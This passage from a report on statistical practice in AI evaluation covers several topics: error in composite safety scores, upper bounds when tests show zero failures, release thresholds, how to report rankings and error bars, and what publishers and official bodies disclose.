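3. About 0.2% of infringements lead to litigation.
4. The service handles 3.6 million requests a year.
5. A successful claim costs about $31,600.

The product is about $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to $10,000. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and errors in the five factors multiply. If each could independently be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of about 12.

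Comparing two models for the same service is easier, because the number of requests, the litigation rate and the cost per claim are the same for both and cancel in the ratio. The ratio then depends only on the failure rates, unless one model's failures are more serious.

The shared factors don't cancel when the models have different numbers of users. In a test of responses to teenagers in crisis, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases involving a suicide attempt. The estimated total burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the estimate assigns 59% of users to its platform and 3% to Claude's. Per interaction, the published figures are lower for GPT-5.6 Sol (about 0.34 units) than for Claude Sonnet 5 (about 0.52). The total is more useful to a health agency deciding where to act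 first, and the figure per interaction is more useful to a school choosing a model.

### A safety score that counts one result twice

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, published a composite safety score for 12 models. Each model received 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then in a form designed to get around its safeguards. The composite is the geometric mean of four sub-scores:

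- the failure rate on the harder version
- the share of incoherent replies
- the increase in failures from the plain version to the harder one
- the gap between the failure rates for two categories of harm

The first and third sub-scores have a correlation of 0.996, because models fail so rarely on plain requests that the increase almost equals the final rate. One result therefore gets about half the weight in a composite that appears to weight four results equally. Pal notes this double counting and offers the composite only as a description, not a calibrated measure.

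The fourth sub-score has a less obvious fault. It gives a better score to a model whose failure rates are similar across the two categories, which a composite meant to measure risk shouldn't do. DeepSeek-V3 failed on 14.8% of requests in one category and 6.3% in the other, a gap of 8.5 points. Phi-3.5-mini failed on 30.4% and 27.3%, a gap of 3.1 points, so it does better on this sub-score although it was less safe in both categories.

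Min-max scaling also makes the results look more reassuring than they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 100 out of 100 because it was the best of the 12 models on every sub-score, yet it still failed on 9.4% of the harder requests.

### When testers see no harm

In tests for severe harms, a score of zero failures is easy to overrate when there were few trials. If one model caused no harmful outcome in 60 trials and another caused two in 600, the observed rates are 0% and 0.33%. The first model seems safer, but it was tested on only a tenth as many trials.

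If a model's true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 60 trials, the bound is 4.9%. The shortcut 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives 5%.

| Harmful outcomes | Trials | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
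| 0 | 60 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 600 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% | 0.1% |

We can't rank the first model as safer, because its true rate of harm could be several times the second's. The data don't show that it is more dangerous either. If its true rate were also 0.33%, it would have an 82% chance of causing no harm in 60 trials.

A Bayesian calculation that starts with every failure rate equally plausible gives only a 25% probability that the first model is safer. That figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, which treats a 50% failure rate as being as likely as a 0.1% rate. An evaluator with good reason to expect low rates would get a different answer and should report that reason.

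The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Sixty variations on one request provide much less evidence than 60 different requests. The risk also depends on how many times a user tries. At a 1% failure rate per attempt, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure.

When failure rates are low, grading errors can be as large as the rates themselves. On plain requests, four of Pal's models each failed only seven or eight times in 400. The 95% interval for seven failures is 0.9% to 3.6%, which is too wide to rank the four models. If the automated grader wrongly marked about 1.8% of safe replies as failures, grading mistakes could explain nearly all of the failures. With so few, human reviewers should check every apparent failure and a random sample of the apparent successes.

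### When a decision needs an upper bound

A rank is useful when all the options are acceptable, or when a team has to decide which problem to work on first. It can't show that a model is safe enough to release, because the safest of 12 models may still be too dangerous. To decide on release, a team needs a limit on acceptable risk and an estimate of how high the model's risk could plausibly be.

Suppose a regulator allows a harmful outcome in at most 2% of trials. The model with two failures in 600 trials passes because the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.0%. The model with no failures in 60 trials doesn't pass yet because its upper bound is 4.9%. It would need 149 trials without a failure to pass. Using the observed failure rate instead would reward developers for testing less, since a model is more likely to show no failures in fewer trials.

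The choice between an upper and a lower bound on the risk score determines who has the burden of proof. If the upper bound must be below the limit, the developer has to show that the model is safe, which suits severe or irreversible harms. If safeguards apply only once the lower bound exceeds the limit, someone else has to show that the model is dangerous, and a small test will rarely do that. This rule may still be reasonable for minor harms that a developer can correct after release.

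Most models face more than one limit. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* bases its thresholds on whether a model would substantially contribute to any one of the catastrophic scenarios the company has identified, so a good result on one scenario can't offset a bad result on another. When a model has to pass on every hazard, the 95% bounds need no correction for multiple comparisons, because a model that exceeds the limit on one hazard could pass only with a lucky result on that hazard, which happens at most 5% of the time.

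This rule will block safe models when tests are small. Suppose a model's true rate is 0.5% on each of ten hazards and the limit is again 2%. With 149 trials per hazard, the model has a 47% chance of passing each one and almost no chance of passing all ten. With 600 trials per hazard, it can fail up to six times on each and still pass, and its chance of passing all ten rises to about 70%.

Even a correct upper bound applies only to the test conditions. Yu and colleagues recommend treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do for bridges. With a threefold margin, the second model's 1.0% bound becomes about 3%, so the model no longer meets the 2% limit. The size of the margin is a matter of judgment, so the regulator should set it before seeing the results.

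Few AI companies state a risk limit precisely enough to compare a risk score with it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They argue that a company should state the most risk it will accept as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on defining that limit, often because its policy used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so they could release a more dangerous model without breaking their own rules if a rival had released one first.

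## Reporting composite scores and rankings

A reader can check a ranking only if the report gives the results and choices behind it.

| What to report | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | A's 70% on T2 has a standard error of 4.6 points as an estimate for all such items, but 3.2 for those 100 items alone. |
| Every task score, with its item count | The reader can then try other weights and estimate the sampling error. |
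| Missing results, and the reason for each | If C's developer withholds its worst score, its average rises from 53.5 to 66.3. |
| Test settings, including the exact model version, reasoning effort, budget, scaffold, attempts and grader | Reasoning effort alone moves GPT-6 Astra from 43 to 57 on the Intelligence Index. |
| Aggregation rule, with its weights, normalization and version number | Halving the weight of T1 puts C ahead of A. |
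| The interval's level and the variation it covers | C's 95% interval is 49 to 58 for these four tasks, but 4 to 103 for a domain they might represent. |
| Differences between models, or rank intervals | Readers can't work out a paired difference from two separate intervals. |
| Sensitivity results | A lead may depend on a single task or a single technical choice. |

Task scores also need exact labels, because one name can cover several tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH to Artificial Analysis's report of the model's accuracy on MATH-500, one version of that mathematics test.

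The version number matters even when the tasks and weights stay the same, because a change in grading can also move scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched three of its grading checks to a newer AI model. Most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points with the same answers, more than twice the gap that later separated the top two models.

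### Rewriting a claim about A and B

"A scores 66.7 and beats B at 46.7." Both averages are correct, but they cover different tasks, and the sentence says nothing about uncertainty. If both models made one attempt per item at the same settings, a report could say this instead:

> B averaged 5 points higher than A on the two tasks on which both were tested, but the difference could be due to chance (95% interval −1.5 to 11.5). The interval accounts for the choice of items and the randomness of single attempts, but not the choice of tasks. A has no result on T4 and B has none on T1, so their overall averages are not comparable. A latent capability model that uses all ten available scores, including those of a third model, C, also puts B ahead, but by less than one standard error.

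| | Items | A | B | B's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 100 | 90 | no result | |
| T2 | 100 | 70 | 75 | 5 (−3.5 to 13.5) |
| T3 | 100 | 40 | 45 | 5 (−4.8 to 14.8) |
| T4 | 100 | no result | 20 | |
| Average of T2 and T3 | 200 | 55 | 60 | 5 (−1.5 to 11.5) |
| Rank among A, B and C | | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | |

The new version doesn't call the models equally good, because a comparison on 200 items would usually fail to detect a true 5-point lead. A headline could be shorter, such as "B scored 5 points higher than A on the two tasks they both took, a gap that could be due to chance." This includes the two facts that overturn the original claim, and the other details can stay in the table.

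### What readers misread in charts

Many charts of AI results show error bars that extend one standard error either side of the score. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, argues that this makes readers overconfident, because they assume the bar is nearly certain to capture the true value when the chance is only about 68%. Arawjo wants developers to plot 95% intervals, which are about twice as long, and to label them.

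Longer bars cause the opposite mistake, because readers tend to treat overlapping bars as a tie. The table shows how to interpret two bars that just touch, assuming the scores have equal standard errors and independent errors.

| Bars that just touch | Chance of a gap at least this large between equal models |
|---|---|
| One standard error each way | 16% |
| 83% intervals | 5% |
| 90% intervals | 2% |
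| 95% intervals | 0.6% |

Experts also misread error bars. Belia and colleagues (2005) asked 473 published researchers to move two averages until their difference was just statistically significant. Many didn't distinguish standard-error bars from confidence intervals, and many overlooked that error bars must be read differently for paired data.

Arawjo accepts that 95% bars make readers too cautious about differences, and considers this reasonable because benchmarks are imperfect measures. This defense is weak because a benchmark's bias can be much larger than the extra caution and can favor either model. There is still a good case for 95% intervals over standard errors when a chart shows one score at a time. For comparing models, plotting the differences is better. Readers then only have to check whether each interval includes zero, and the intervals can account for the models being tested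 on the same items.

Bar charts can also mislead readers about uncertainty. Arawjo reports that Correll and Gleicher (2014) found that people consider values inside the bar more likely than values just above it, even when both are equally far from the score. People also treat values inside an error bar as possible and rule out all values outside it.

Graded shading makes the edge of an interval look less like a sharp cutoff. In Arawjo's version, the 95% interval is solid, and the color fades to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and 2% at the edge of the 99.9% interval. C's average of 53.5 would have a solid block from 49.4 to 57.6, fading out at about 46.6 and 60.4. In Correll and Gleicher's experiments, people drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots than from bar charts with error bars, though the gradients they tested used a different formula from Arawjo's. Violin plots,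 which are wider where values are more plausible, did as well as gradient plots. Readers may also take Arawjo's solid block to mean that every value inside it is equally plausible, although values near the center fit the data better.

Tiers and rank intervals show the order of the models but not the size of the gaps between them. Two models near a tier boundary may not be clearly different, though readers may assume they are if they fall in different tiers. Readers may also take a rank interval to mean that each rank in it is equally likely. A and B both have a rank interval of 1 to 3, yet with a flat prior there is a 94% probability that B is better on the tasks they share. A report that uses rank intervals should therefore print the scores and differences beside them.

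### What publishers disclose

Most published results omit basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the output limit. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and grouped them by model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5% of the groups, the record lacked at least one of these settings. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' contained none. The audit relies on structured records, so it may miss settings that a developer gives only in the text of a report.

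Only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold ignores sampling error. In the earlier example of A on T2, two single runs on the same 100 items would differ by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time. Some of the 94 disagreements could therefore be due to chance, but it is hard to tell which because the settings are missing.

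Epoch AI discloses much more than this. Its methodology gives the ECI's formula, priors, entry rule, clipping limits and interval level. It also states the checks a fit must pass, such as close agreement between separate sequences of random draws. This is nearly everything a statistician would need to rebuild the index from the scores.

Epoch AI's "SOTA" (state of the art) labels reflect less of the uncertainty than its intervals do. A table it made with the earlier, non-Bayesian fit gives the label to 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, each with a higher estimate than the one before. But if the errors are independent, only one of the 12 new leaders, o1, led its predecessor by more than 1.96 standard errors. Errors shared through the scale could make some of the other leads clearer than they are under that assumption. The same table supports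 a rise of 14 points a year at the frontier, which doesn't depend on any single lead being real.

Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index's weights, item counts, runs per item, temperatures and output limits, along with many of its prompts and graders. It retries a failed request up to 30 times and withholds results affected by persistent failures. These details are enough to calculate the upper bound on the index's sampling error given earlier, but not enough for a paired comparison. Artificial Analysis also shows 95% intervals beside its image and video rankings, which are based on people's votes between outputs.

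Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, gives some of the clearest advice from a developer. It recommends reporting the difference between two models with its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the models' item scores. That correlation was typically 0.3 to 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. Anthropic's own charts don't always meet this standard. Arawjo found that Anthropic described the error bars in one recent set of results only as the product of "bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals. Taken literally, the phrase means resampling a model's attempts at each problem, which would leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

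Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave a range for the change in the company's ECI trend instead of a single figure. The range is a useful sensitivity result, but outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic's version of the index relies partly on internal benchmarks, according to the third-party notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

Arawjo found similar gaps elsewhere. Scale AI, which runs several leaderboards, printed a margin after each score but called it only a "range". The only clearly labeled 95% intervals Arawjo found were for METR's time horizons, and the error bars were almost too faint to see.

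### Official guidance

Official advice covers single benchmarks better than composites. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with a section on analyzing and reporting results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the guide recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what a benchmark covers. Since either is acceptable, a publisher can follow this advice and still mislead readers with a chart that doesn't label which one its error bars show.

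NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3) asks evaluators to define which kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose their assumptions. On GPQA Diamond, the usual standard error gave valid intervals for accuracy on all similar questions, but those intervals were too wide for accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Readers therefore need to know which kind of accuracy an interval estimates before they can judge whether its width is right.

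The UK's AISI has concentrated on calculation methods such as HiBayES. A later study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, added its statistical models to that software. It found that ignoring groups in the data biased the estimates and could create false differences between AI models. Resampling whole groups did not fully solve the problem, because the resulting estimates shifted substantially with the amount and structure of the data.

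Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which produced *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide advises evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Evaluators who use different prompts should record every change and its effect on the results, which would show whether one model received more tuning than the others. The guide states that it does not cover how to interpret results.

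NIST has piloted its own composite index for AI, called CoRIx, and lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the features still under development.

### One number or a profile

A composite score is most useful for tracking progress, because it can cover years in which individual benchmarks saturate. If the publisher fixes the rule for combining results in advance, a developer also can't promote whichever category makes its model look best. The score is less useful for describing one model. Epoch AI says that an ECI value is meaningless on its own and that a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

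Someone choosing a model for a particular job needs separate scores for different kinds of work. Mistral Large 4 scores 26 overall on the Intelligence Index but 40.6 for knowledge work. A model that scored 30 in every category would rank above it overall but score 10.6 points lower for knowledge work.

A profile can also include qualities other than accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for this in the case of AI agents, drawing on research into their reliability. Suppose one agent always completes the same 70 of 100 tasks, while another has a 70% chance of completing each task. Their average accuracy is the same, but an employer could safely give the first agent the 70 tasks it always completes.

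The scores in a profile are less precise than the total. The science category of the Intelligence Index has only 110 items in two tasks, so by the same calculation as before, its standard error could be as high as 4.8 points, compared with 1.7 for the whole index. If two models' errors were independent, a gap of up to 13 points in science could be due to chance. If a profile omits intervals, readers may mistake chance differences for specialties.

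For a general leaderboard, the best format is a total with the category scores below it and an interval for each. For severe hazards, separate scores and limits are safer, because a total can hide a dangerous result. A publisher that gives both a total and category scores should take them from the same date. Raschka notes that Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase rating in its official total while the published rating can still change, so the four category scores may no longer average to the total.
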